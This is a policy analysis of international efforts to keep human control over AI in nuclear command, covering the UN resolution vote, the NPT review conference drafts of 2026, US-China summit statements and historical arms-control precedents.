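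The wider dispute over disarmament may still have influenced the three countries behind the Western statement. The statement covers nine texts on nuclear weapons and gives only three sentences to AI. It rejects several other resolutions because the three countries consider their account of disarmament duties one-sided. Diplomats who face a long list of such texts every autumn may treat a new one from Mexico, a leading supporter of disarmament, as part of a familiar campaign. The evidence is circumstantial, but it fits the similarity between the vote on AI and the vote on the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW).

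### Does control of NC3 mean more than control of a launch?

The resolution clearly goes further than China and India's own promises. Both have said that humans will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. That promise would permit the automated chain of command that Lin imagines, in which the leader decides but knows only what software has reported. Paragraph 1 of the resolution would also require human control of the warning system. China may have abstained partly because it had accepted only the narrower commitment. It may also have had other reasons, including its general caution about nuclear transparency.

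The promise made by the United States, Britain and France is closer to what the resolution demands, because it already covers actions that inform a decision. The table compares the possible commitments in four cases, though the answers depend on how strictly one reads each text.

| Case | Promise about the decision alone (China, India) | Promise by the United States, Britain and France | Paragraph 1 of the resolution |
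|---|---|---|---|
| Software launches a missile by itself | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Software reports an attack to the leader with no human check | Allowed | Forbidden | Probably forbidden |
| Software reroutes an order around a broken cable, under general supervision | Allowed | Depends on whether the action is "critical" | Probably allowed |
| Software predicts when a radio will need repair, with no supervision | Allowed | Probably allowed | Forbidden if the radio is part of NC3 |

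The resolution is broader than the three Western states' promise in one respect, because it covers whole systems rather than only "critical" actions. Read strictly, it could require humans to oversee the software in every component. But its standard for human control may be weaker. An officer might provide the "oversight" it calls for by supervising a system and being able to shut it down, whereas the human "involvement" the Western states promise arguably requires a person to take part in each critical action.

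So the resolution would have required the three countries to give up little beyond what they had already promised, and they did not claim otherwise in their joint explanation. They could have supported it and stated that they understood "control and oversight" to mean what they had promised in 2022. A state that wanted room to automate its warning systems would have a stronger reason to object.

The votes against the resolution and the abstentions are weak evidence that anyone plans to hand nuclear decisions to AI, though Bjertén and Varella, who write for a disarmament campaign, think they signal "grave danger". France, Britain and the United States renewed their promise of human control in the statement explaining their opposition. North Korea and Israel are more worrying because they voted no without having made any known promise. Still, their votes reveal little about their command systems,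 since both often oppose resolutions on nuclear weapons for other reasons.

### Why is a promise easier to make than a vote?

Neither a promise nor a General Assembly resolution is legally binding, so the states that voted no were not simply avoiding a legal duty. But a yes vote would have endorsed wording that Mexico and others had drafted, and given other governments a text to quote if a nuclear-armed state later changed its policy. When the United States shortened its promise in 2026, it did not have to reconcile the new version with a resolution it had supported.

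Lawyers may also have worried about customary international law, the unwritten rules that come from what states consistently do and accept as binding. In 1996 the International Court of Justice said that General Assembly resolutions can be evidence that such a rule is emerging. It found that earlier resolutions against nuclear weapons did not show this, partly because so many states had voted against them or abstained. A nuclear-armed state that votes no each year therefore weakens any later claim that it has accepted such a rule.

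The United States, Britain, France, Israel and Pakistan told the 2025 session that the TPNW does not contribute to customary law. The same concern about customary law would give them a reason to keep human control as a national policy instead of letting it become an international rule. However, they did not raise this concern about the AI resolution, which never mentions the TPNW.

The separate vote on paragraph 4, which put the subject on the next year's agenda, is good evidence that the opponents objected to more than the resolution's wording. The committee approved the paragraph by 101 votes to seven, with 43 abstentions. Argentina, Burundi, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States voted against it, and none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it. Belgium, Canada and Japan abstained on the whole resolution but supported further discussion, so a government could do both.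 The United States also wanted states to stop submitting the same nuclear resolutions every year, but that complaint fits this resolution poorly because the committee was considering it for the first time.

A government that wants to reassure others could do most of what paragraph 2 of the resolution asks without supporting the resolution itself. The United States, Britain and France have already published their promise, and they could also specify which steps in early warning and planning need a person's approval. China and India could extend their promises to cover the information behind the decision as well as the decision itself.

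Paragraph 4 put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for the autumn of 2026, but it did not oblige any state to propose or vote for a stronger text. Support for human control still comes mainly from countries without nuclear weapons. In December 2026, the members of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) called for it at their conference, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states belongs to that treaty.

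## How did human control of nuclear weapons drop out of the 2026 Non-Proliferation Treaty text?

The president of the 2026 review conference cut the passage on human control of nuclear weapons from the draft agreement on 21 May, a day before the conference failed. At least one nuclear-weapon state probably objected to the passage, and no government is known to have made keeping it a condition for accepting the rest. The conference failed mainly over a sentence about Iran that was unrelated to AI.

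The NPT has 191 members. Those without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, the five nuclear-weapon states promise to pursue disarmament, and all may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea says it has left. At each review conference, the members try to agree by consensus on a final document, which is not a treaty. A sentence on human control in an adopted document would therefore have had the consent of all five nuclear-weapon states. Six months earlier, none of the five had voted for the General Assembly's demand for human control.

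The previous review conference, in 2022, had barely touched the subject. *The Nuclear Order and Emerging Technologies*, a report from King's College London, quotes a draft that asked states to refrain from actions with new technologies "that could increase nuclear risks". The draft did not explain how such actions could increase them, and it was not adopted because Russia blocked consensus. António Guterres opened the 2026 conference on 27 April by warning that the treaty must evolve to survive the age of AI (United Nations, *Warheads proliferate, decades-old nuclear weapons treaty must evolve, warns UN chief*, 2026). Alvira (2025), in *Depoliticising AI within the NPT Review Process*, had predicted "resistance and even backlash" on AI in nuclear command, and suggested starting with less sensitive uses, such as helping nuclear inspectors.

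### The passage in five drafts

Do Hung Viet, Vietnam's UN ambassador, presided over the conference. He circulated a first draft on 6 May, unusually early, and revised it four times.

| Draft | On human control | On technology |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 6 May | "effective maintenance of human control over nuclear weapons at all times" | Measures against risks from "emerging technologies" |
| Rev.1, 13 May | "human control and involvement over decisions to employ nuclear weapons" | Adds "in particular artificial intelligence" |
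| Rev.2, 17 May | "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control and involvement" | Still names AI, and adds "potential benefits" |
| Rev.3, 21 May | Nothing | "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies" |
| CRP.4, 22 May | Nothing | The same discussions |

The wording of the first three drafts comes from two unsigned, unverified comparisons, both titled *NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document*. The comparisons match the phrases that the United Nations, the Arms Control Association and the nuclear policy researcher Hassan Elbahtimy quote separately.

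Many states supported the zero draft's wording on human control, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026). Several wanted the draft to add that humans must always control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and several said it did not do enough about AI in NC3. According to the association's *Into the Final Week*, Rev.1 named AI because of their pressure. Neither report identifies these states.

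They got less than they had asked for. Rev.1 mentioned decisions to use nuclear weapons, but this replaced the broader wording about the weapons themselves. Like China's and India's promises, the new wording would not clearly cover early-warning software. Rev.1 also welcomed the nuclear-weapon states' existing statements and took the word "involvement" from the promise by the United States, Britain and France. These changes brought the passage closer to what these governments had already said.

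According to the *NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document*, Rev.2 strengthened the text by adding "full and" before "effective", but weakened it by dropping two examples of the risks: the mixing of conventional and nuclear forces, and interference in command and control. It also asked states to make the most of the technology's benefits for disarmament and non-proliferation. Most importantly, it still called for discussions "with a view to agreeing measures" against the risks of AI, which could have been a first step towards negotiations.

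Rev.3 removed all of this. It kept only the phrase about risks and benefits, in a list of topics for reducing nuclear risk, according to Elbahtimy's *One Day To Go* (2026). The nuclear-weapon states were now to "explore voluntary measures". The final draft, CRP.4, kept that phrase and did not restore the language on human control, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), which calls this draft "Rev.4". On new technologies, the final draft was weaker than the failed 2022 draft, which had at least asked states for some restraint.

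### Did Russia object alone?

On the afternoon of 18 May, delegations went through Rev.2 one paragraph at a time in an open meeting. When they finished paragraph 6, Viet reminded them that 85 more remained and asked for wording that could win consensus instead of restated positions. Human control was in paragraph 59, and the transcript, the United Nations' *Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation* (2026), ends while delegations were discussing paragraphs 10 to 14.

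The next day some states asked to close the meeting, and civil society and other observers were shut out, according to Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 7* (2026). Rev.3 appeared early on 21 May without the passage, which had therefore been dropped during closed talks. The public record does not show who asked Viet to remove it.

One account, *The Bomb Wins Again* (Rauf, 2026), names Russia as the country that "alone had opposed" the language on AI in nuclear command in earlier drafts. It says Russia had insisted on wording "so hedged as to be meaningless". Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), knew the texts well because he had compared the last two drafts paragraph by paragraph for diplomats in Vienna. The vague phrase in Rev.3 also fits his description of what Russia wanted.

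Other detailed accounts of the conference do not confirm his claim. The Arms Control Association reported from New York on the debates over the zero draft and Rev.1, when Russian opposition to "earlier drafts" should have been visible. It recorded Russian objections to a "norm" against nuclear testing, to more urgent language on disarmament and to a call for no first use of nuclear weapons, but none to the AI passage. These reports are summaries and may have left out such an objection. Rauf also lists the removal of the AI language among the changes in the final draft, although it had already been removed in Rev.3.

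Rauf does not give Russia's reasons. The most likely ones are those its delegate gave the First Committee in October 2025. The delegate argued that a demand for human control was premature without shared definitions, and that nuclear-armed states should discuss the matter mainly among themselves. Both arguments would apply to Rev.2, which left human control undefined and called for all NPT members to take part in the discussions. Russia does not reject the principle of human control. In a December 2024 comment to the UN, quoted by the Arms Control Association, it called human control over weapons with AI "an important constraint".

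Rev.2 would also have meant a bigger change for Russia than for the other four nuclear-weapon states, which had all promised that humans would control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so Russia plausibly opposed it. Whether Russia was alone is much less clear, because the United States, Britain and France had also voted against the General Assembly's demand.

### Did the passage get crowded out, or did the nuclear-weapon states reject it?

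Any member could block the whole document over a single paragraph, so every extra paragraph added some risk. If each paragraph had an independent 1% chance of provoking a veto, all 93 operative paragraphs in Rev.2 would survive 39% of the time, and all 45 in Rev.3 would survive 64% of the time. Real objections are more common than this and are not independent, but a president who wants an agreement still has the same reason to cut paragraphs. When Viet presented Rev.3, he asked states to judge it as a whole and not to improve its paragraphs, according to Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 8*.

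The easiest paragraphs to cut are those that nobody will block the agreement to keep, and paragraphs on new subjects are often among them. Delegates defending an older subject can cite wording that an earlier conference adopted. On 18 May they repeatedly asked Viet to return to the language of 2010, when members last agreed on a substantive document. No earlier conference had adopted wording on human control.

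What happened to the paragraph on nuclear sharing, the stationing of American nuclear weapons in allied countries, supports this explanation. On 18 May the Netherlands, Italy, Poland and Belgium asked Viet to delete the paragraph, and the United States wanted its first sentence removed. Egypt, speaking for the Arab states, defended it, as did Brazil, South Africa and Cuba. The paragraph remained in Rev.3 and was dropped only in the final draft. The passage on human control had many supporters and faced far less open opposition, yet it was dropped one draft earlier.

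But how hard a paragraph's supporters fought for it seems to have mattered more than how new its subject was. Rev.3 also dropped all mention of arms control between the United States and Russia, one of the oldest subjects in these reviews, after their last such treaty, New START, expired in February. The final draft still mentioned the TPNW, which dates only from 2017, although France had said it could not accept the reference. Rauf attributes this to the determination of the TPNW's 99 members. Support for the nuclear test ban treaty also survived American attempts to remove it, because most of the conference insisted on it.

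The other explanation is that the nuclear-weapon states did not want the passage. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the five states worked together to "methodically eliminate" from the drafts specific commitments to reduce the number and role of nuclear weapons. This is only indirect evidence about human control. Still, Elbahtimy found that Rev.3 also retreated from two other safeguards suggested in Rev.2: keeping nuclear forces at the "lowest feasible levels of alert" and agreeing to notify each other and exchange data.

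Viet most likely removed the phrase about human control because a state had objected to it, or because he expected one to. A need to save space cannot explain the choice, since "Maintain human control over decisions to employ nuclear weapons" is nine words long, the same length as the phrase about emerging technologies that he kept.

The two explanations complement each other. One nuclear-weapon state's objection was enough to put the passage at risk, and Viet had little to lose by dropping it if its supporters would still accept the document. That they were willing to is an inference, since they may have fought for the passage in the closed meetings. But states without nuclear weapons were also trying to save language on disarmament, nuclear testing and attacks on nuclear plants, and they could not threaten to walk out over all of it.

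### The sentence on Iran

The conference failed mainly because of a dispute over Iran's nuclear programme. The United States and Israel had bombed Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025 and again in 2026. The United States wanted the document to fault Iran for breaking its inspection agreement with the IAEA, while Iran wanted it to condemn the attacks. The zero draft expressed concern about both the breach and the attacks, and each country objected to the part about its own conduct.

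The final draft no longer criticized the attacks. It still had a paragraph about compliance, which ended by stressing that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Elbahtimy (2026) notes in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that this was the only paragraph still in brackets. The treaty already forbids Iran to acquire nuclear weapons, so the sentence would have changed little in law, but it singled out Iran without mentioning the attacks on it. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on language faulting Iran and that Iran refused.

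Viet withdrew the draft rather than put it to the conference, where an objector would have had to block it in public. He said afterwards that he had wanted to stay neutral. He called the Iran sentence "a very important reason" for the failure but said other sections had also caused difficulties. Many delegations expressed concerns about the final text in their closing remarks, according to Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 9*. Japan, South Korea and some European states were unhappy that Viet had dropped paragraphs on North Korea and on the Ukrainian nuclear plant that Russia occupies. The draft might therefore have failed even if the United States and Iran had reached a deal.

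The final draft, which the conference failed to adopt, did not mention human control. On AI, the only direct loss was a suggestion that nuclear-weapon states discuss emerging technologies. Members may also have lost an indirect way to raise the subject, because the draft provided for structured discussions of the nuclear-weapon states' national reports in the next review cycle. The American and Russian reports for 2026 both describe the human role in decisions on nuclear use, so other governments could have asked which systems that role covers. These discussions would have taken place in a "private plenary", probably without civil society in the room.

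On the last day, the United States tried to save the section on reviewing the treaty by moving it into a separate decision. Japan supported this, but Russia opposed it, and China said that adopting "part of the package" was not feasible. A passage on human control would probably have met the same objection if it had stayed in the draft until the end. The next preparatory meeting is in 2028, and the next review conference is in 2031.

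## What have the United States, China and Russia managed to agree among themselves?

The United States, China and Russia have made no joint promise about AI in nuclear forces, although they could agree on limits among themselves without a UN vote or an NPT conference. So far the United States and China have affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and have agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents. Russia is not part of these arrangements.

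### From Geneva to Lima

In November 2023, at a summit in Woodside, California, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to work together on AI risks. Their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for the first talks between the two governments devoted to AI. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology, and the meeting ended without a joint statement. That year each country co-sponsored the other's General Assembly resolution on AI, but neither resolution covered military uses.

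Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office, and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). WUTC's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) noted that China had never said this before. An official Chinese summary made the same point, according to Dawn. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, found little else that was new in the American account, which largely repeated the American account of the two leaders' earlier meeting in Woodside.

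### What does the sentence cover?

The sentence covers the choice to use nuclear weapons, but not the warning, assessment and planning that come before it. An automated chain of command like the one Lin imagines would therefore comply with it, as long as the leader made the final choice.

The wording Biden agreed with China also leaves out what happens after the decision. His own policy, the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, was much broader. According to the Arms Control Association, it promised a human in the loop for all critical actions that inform or execute a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

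Although the sentence comes in a paragraph about AI, it does not mention AI, so on a natural reading it also rules out fully automatic launches by older systems without AI.

The leaders did not define "control" or say who has to exercise it. They also did not promise to report on their systems or to meet again about them. On other military uses of AI, they said only that both countries should weigh the risks and develop the technology in a "prudent and responsible manner".

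### Why was this possible when wider texts were not?

The promise was an easy place to start because neither side was about to break it. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters in Lima that there was no imminent risk of anyone handing control of nuclear weapons to AI (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). He saw a longer-term danger in two nuclear powers with advanced AI being unable to agree on "basically anything" about either technology.

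The Lima sentence also avoided arms control. China had suspended its nuclear arms control talks with the United States in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan, but it accepted the sentence four months later. Sullivan distinguished arms control, which concerns how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them, from risk reduction, which aims to prevent mistakes. China could promise human control without discussing the size of its arsenal or accepting a lower limit than anyone else.

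When a reporter asked Sullivan why China had agreed to this after refusing the text from the Seoul summit on military AI in September, he replied that only China could explain that. The texts suggest two reasons. The Seoul paragraph covered every action critical to "informing and executing" a nuclear decision, so it extended to warning systems that China was still building. And in Seoul, China would have been one of about 60 states endorsing a document at a summit hosted by an American ally, whereas in Lima it negotiated one sentence with the United States as an equal. The second reason may matter as much as the first, since China also did not endorse the A Coruña text, which did not mention nuclear weapons.

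### What did the Trump administration do with it?

Sullivan said that Biden's team had received no assurances that Donald Trump would honour the Lima agreement. The Trump administration has not renounced it, and has renewed the separate American promise of human control. China went slightly further on its own in November 2025, when a government white paper called for "all relevant weapons systems" to be under human control. That wording covers more weapons than the Lima agreement but does not clearly cover early warning. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no active discussions between the major nuclear-armed states on how to put human control into practice.

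Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. At the first summit, in Beijing in May, they discussed guardrails for AI but signed nothing (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). In July, China's foreign ministry nevertheless spoke of an "important consensus" between the leaders on AI and said it was willing to carry it out (Global Times, *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders' AI consensus*, 2026).

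The second summit, in Washington in September, produced more. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met. Officials from both countries had also just held their first AI dialogue under Trump. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls it the countries' first, but they had already held talks in Geneva two years earlier.

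On the morning of 24 September, Trump said he expected no new guardrails on AI. "I want to leave it exactly where it is", he said, adding that China took the same position, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Late the next night, the White House announced a dialogue on AI's "risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump may not have changed his mind in between, since neither measure limits the technology and he may not have counted them as guardrails.

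China confirmed both items in a list of eight outcomes, reproduced in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The list also says the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", but it does not mention AI in nuclear weapons. The two governments' accounts differ on what to call the technology, a minor point that shows how loosely they had coordinated. The White House said both sides had agreed on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout.

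Analysts quoted by CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough in September but thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating. Whether they can depends on details the governments have not published. Berkowitz notes it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The channel would presumably cover an AI model that broke into another country's power grid, but it might not cover a fault in a missile-warning program, which could be far more dangerous.

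A channel also works only if both governments use it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. China had cut off several military contacts the previous summer to protest against a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, and the two sides restored them only after the Woodside summit. If China cuts off contact during disputes, the channel may close when it is most useful. This is a good reason to establish routine talks before a crisis, as Kelly and colleagues recommend. The next session of the AI dialogue was due in November 2026, but neither government is known to have announced that it took place.

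### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC the two had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI. Reuters reported the interview in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is more general and does not mention military decisions.

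| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Military decisions | Bessent: humans always involved | Not mentioned |
| AI in general | Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation | Xi: both countries should ensure AI "always remains under human control" |
| AI in nuclear weapons | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Who is said to have agreed | Both leaders | Nobody; the words are Xi's |
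| How it became public | A television interview | A report by the state news agency |

Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports Trump's warning about regulation. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the US and Chinese leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, but it is a second-hand summary and does not list any.

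The accounts are compatible, since AI that "always" stays under human control would also do so in war. But no written statement from either government contains the agreement that Bessent described. He presented it as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip, which gave him a reason to make a loose exchange sound like a firm agreement. By 28 November, neither side had explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

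Bessent first said the agreement covered "any military decisions", but later in the interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version could restrict a weapon that shoots down drones faster than a person can react, while the second would change almost nothing. The American campaign against Iran, including the strike on the school in Minab, would have complied with the second version because people ordered the campaign and selected its targets.

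For nuclear weapons, the second version adds nothing to the Lima sentence and may be weaker. It covers any nuclear launch, since a launch would be a major operation, but a person can be "involved" in a launch without controlling it. According to Løvold, American pressure helped weaken the draft mandate for the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons the evening before Bessent spoke. The administration was willing to affirm human involvement alongside Xi, but it resisted a forum that could have made it a rule.

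The US and Chinese militaries do have a more practical arrangement for encounters at sea and in the air, a set of rules the two countries wrote in 2014. Their officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, reviewed how both sides had followed the rules, and agreed on an agenda for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026). Military AI has no equivalent rules, but the Shanghai meeting shows that the rivalry does not prevent this kind of work.

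### What keeps Washington and Beijing from going further?

China's arsenal is growing but still much smaller than America's. The Stockholm institute SIPRI estimated in early 2025 that China had about 600 warheads and the United States about 3,700 in its military stockpile. China has long argued that the United States and Russia should make deep cuts before it joins talks on limits. It has reason to worry that a limit would make its disadvantage permanent, and that the inspections needed to enforce it would help an enemy find China's missiles.

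The United States sees China as adding nuclear weapons quickly and refusing to discuss them. At the 2026 NPT conference, the American delegation pointed to China's build-up and said it had proposed multilateral talks on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, calls the offer vague and thinks talks among five countries with such different forces could lead to more inaction. The proposal did at least include risk reduction, the category in which China had accepted the Lima sentence.

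AI should in principle be easier to discuss than warheads, because a promise of human control does not depend on how many weapons a country has, but the size of a country's force does matter once the talks reach early warning. If China said which warning tasks a person performs, it would reveal something about whether it is moving towards launch on warning. This is more sensitive for China because it has fewer missiles and would lose a larger share of them if an enemy learned how to delay or deceive its sensors.

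Another problem is that the United States sees AI as a race. Berkowitz recalls Trump saying that the main thing in AI is to beat China. Bessent argued that competition had "nothing to do with" the Shenzhen understanding. This is plausible for a bare promise of human involvement, because neither country gives up speed by keeping a person at the last step. But a rule that required officers to spend several minutes checking a machine's assessment would slow decisions, and a government that thinks it is in a race will not want a delay that its rival might avoid. Such a government is therefore more likely to make promises about the final decision than about the work that leads to it.

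Chip controls worsen the same divide. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China partly to keep them out of Chinese weapons. At Lima, Xi complained about this in his opening remarks, and Sullivan defended it as preventing China from using the chips against America and its allies. In September 2026 Xi said the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). Washington tightened the controls again just before Shenzhen, BigGo Finance reports. Afterwards Bessent said Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the most advanced China could buy under licence.

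Beijing may see an American request for restraint in military AI as part of an effort to keep China behind. Still, the Lima sentence came out of a meeting where the leaders argued about chips, and the September agreements came while the chip controls were in force. The dispute over chips makes broader cooperation less likely but has not prevented modest steps.

### Russia and the end of New START

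New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Kimball writes that the two countries are now without agreed limits for the first time since 1972, and that no nuclear-armed states are negotiating new ones. At the NPT conference, Russia and China urged the United States to consider Russia's offer to keep to the treaty's limits for one more year while exploring a successor. The Trump administration had promised a "new era" of multilateral arms control, but Kimball judges that by September it had not engaged constructively with either country.

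New START did not restrict software, so its end removed no limit on AI, but the treaty mattered indirectly. American and Russian experts met in its commission to settle practical questions, and similar meetings would have been a natural place to raise AI in warning systems. Its inspections and data exchanges also gave each side some confidence about the other's forces. Without them, both sides depend more on their own sensors and intelligence and have more reason to assume the worst. Most of this loss came before the treaty ended in 2026, because Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine.

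The war has also blocked other talks. In January 2024 Russia rejected an American offer to discuss nuclear arms control separately from Ukraine, saying it saw no basis for such talks while the West supported Kyiv. The fighting continues, with Russia using drones and the United States supplying Ukraine with intelligence, so any talks on restraint would be between a government that is killing Ukrainian soldiers and one that is helping to kill Russian soldiers.

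Russia has not joined another government in a pledge like the Lima sentence. It has only described its own practice. Dean said publicly in May 2024 that Washington would welcome a Russian promise, but there is no public record of Washington privately offering Moscow a joint statement.

Russia could probably accept the Lima wording without changing its declared practice. Perimeter might be an obstacle, if it really can launch without a final human decision. A more likely obstacle is that Russia would want concessions in return. It wants to include the subject in wider talks on strategic stability, and Washington has little reason to make concessions on missile defence in exchange for a sentence that Russia says it already follows. Russia wants nuclear-armed states to discuss the matter among themselves, but it has yet to join any such discussion.

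### Do promises between rivals count for much?

Supporters of bilateral promises argue that an order from Xi or Trump could change nuclear command procedures, which a UN vote cannot do. They also argue that reassurance between the United States and China matters more than reassurance from anyone else, because these are the two countries most likely to fight a war with advanced AI on both sides, and their fears of each other drive automation. Sullivan called the Lima sentence a "foundation" for more work on nuclear risk, and arms control between rivals has often started with small steps.

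Critics can answer that the sentence committed each side only to what it was willing to do, so a rival learns little from it. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a government sees a 5% chance that its rival secretly plans to automate nuclear launches. If a rival with such a plan would still make the promise nine times out of ten, the promise should lower the estimate only to about 4.5%. The estimate would fall further only if the promise were hard for a cheat to make, and nobody can check from outside whether this one is being kept.

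The criticism is right about reassurance, but even a non-binding promise can help officers object to an automated system and make the policy harder to drop quietly. These effects are modest, and they are weaker for Shenzhen than for Lima because officials can't quote the Shenzhen text, which hasn't been published.

Sullivan's claim about a foundation is easier to test, because it depends on what the governments built afterwards. In the two years since Lima, they have agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel, which is more than they had before. But neither China's list of the September outcomes nor its account of Shenzhen repeats the nuclear sentence or extends it to early warning. Kimball had urged Trump and Xi to use the September summit to open high-level talks on nuclear risk and rules for AI in nuclear weapons systems. The dialogue they announced could cover those subjects, but its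 published mandate does not require it to.

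## What does earlier arms control suggest about the prospects?

Rival powers have often agreed on how to communicate in a crisis and how their ships should behave near each other, and they have also banned weapons they barely wanted. But they have rarely given up a useful weapon when they couldn't check whether others had done the same. This history suggests that a channel for discussing incidents or a short joint promise about nuclear launches has a fair chance. A treaty on autonomous weapons is realistic only without the main military powers, and a limit on AI in nuclear warning systems is unlikely any time soon.

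### Six agreements on the same four points

Two of the six agreements in the table do not limit any weapon. The 1963 hotline was a teletype link between Washington and Moscow. The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement required American and Soviet crews to keep clear of each other and barred them from aiming guns at each other's ships in mock attacks.

| Agreement | How useful was the weapon or practice? | Could others check compliance? | Did the main powers join? | What set the talks moving? |
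|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | No weapon limited | Yes, operators at both ends test the line | Yes, the United States and the Soviet Union | The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 |
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Harassing ships had some value, but put both navies at risk | Yes, crews see each other | Yes, the same two | Collisions and near misses in the 1960s |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Low in battle: slow and hard to aim | No inspections | Yes, but the Soviet Union cheated | The United States gave up its own programme in 1969 |
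| Ban on blinding lasers, 1995 | Modest, and armies kept lasers that dazzle temporarily | No inspections, though use would leave injured soldiers | Yes | A campaign before any army had fielded the weapon |
| Mine ban, 1997 | High for defending a long border | Partly, through reports on stockpiles | No: the United States, Russia and China stayed out | Civilian casualties and a failed CCW negotiation |
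| Cluster munitions treaty, 2008 | High against wide targets such as air bases | Partly, through reports on stockpiles | No: the same three stayed out | Civilian casualties, and the example of the mine ban |

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) gives the most useful account of why such efforts succeed, drawing on cases from ancient rules against poisoned arrows to modern nuclear treaties. Scharre and Lamberth first ask whether states want a limit, which depends on a weapon's military value and on how horrible or destabilising it seems. Military value usually matters most. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than poison gas, yet states have kept them and mostly given up gas.

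A limit is more workable if it draws a clear line, armies can obey it in battle, each side can see what the other does, and few states have to agree. Whether it is legally binding seems to make little difference, because fear that an enemy will respond in kind restrains armies more than fear of a court. States broke binding rules on bombing cities in the Second World War, while an informal group of exporters has restricted the spread of materials for chemical weapons since 1985.

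If that is right, the dispute in Geneva over the word "protocol" mattered less than either side thought. Voluntary texts on military AI may still fail, because informal restraint lasts when each side can see a breach and respond to it, and the existing declarations on AI include no way to detect one.

### Which cases resemble autonomous weapons?

Mines are the closest match to military AI. They explode without a further human decision, armies valued them and already had millions, and the strongest powers refused to give them up.

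Supporters of a treaty would prefer the example of blinding lasers, which states banned by consensus in the CCW. That ban shows that agreement is possible even when every state has a veto. In the same year, the same forum failed to ban mines, and only 14 countries supported a ban. Both decisions required consensus, and the greater military value of mines probably explains much of the difference in results. Autonomous weapons were perhaps more like lasers when the CCW took them up in 2013, but they are more like mines now that armies use them in war.

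The older cases also suggest a weakness in the draft rules on autonomous weapons. Scharre and Lamberth find that complete bans usually work better than partial restrictions, which allow a weapon in some circumstances and forbid it in others. In 1980 the CCW required armies to keep mines away from towns or mark the minefields. Many armies ignored this, and by the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries. Limits on how long an autonomous weapon may search, and over what area, are also partial restrictions. The Red Cross proposal to ban autonomous weapons that target people would be a clearer rule.

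Negotiators can still make exceptions by writing them into a treaty's definitions. The mine ban forbids anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances" but defines the term to exclude mines that vehicles set off. A treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise exclude systems that only shoot down incoming missiles.

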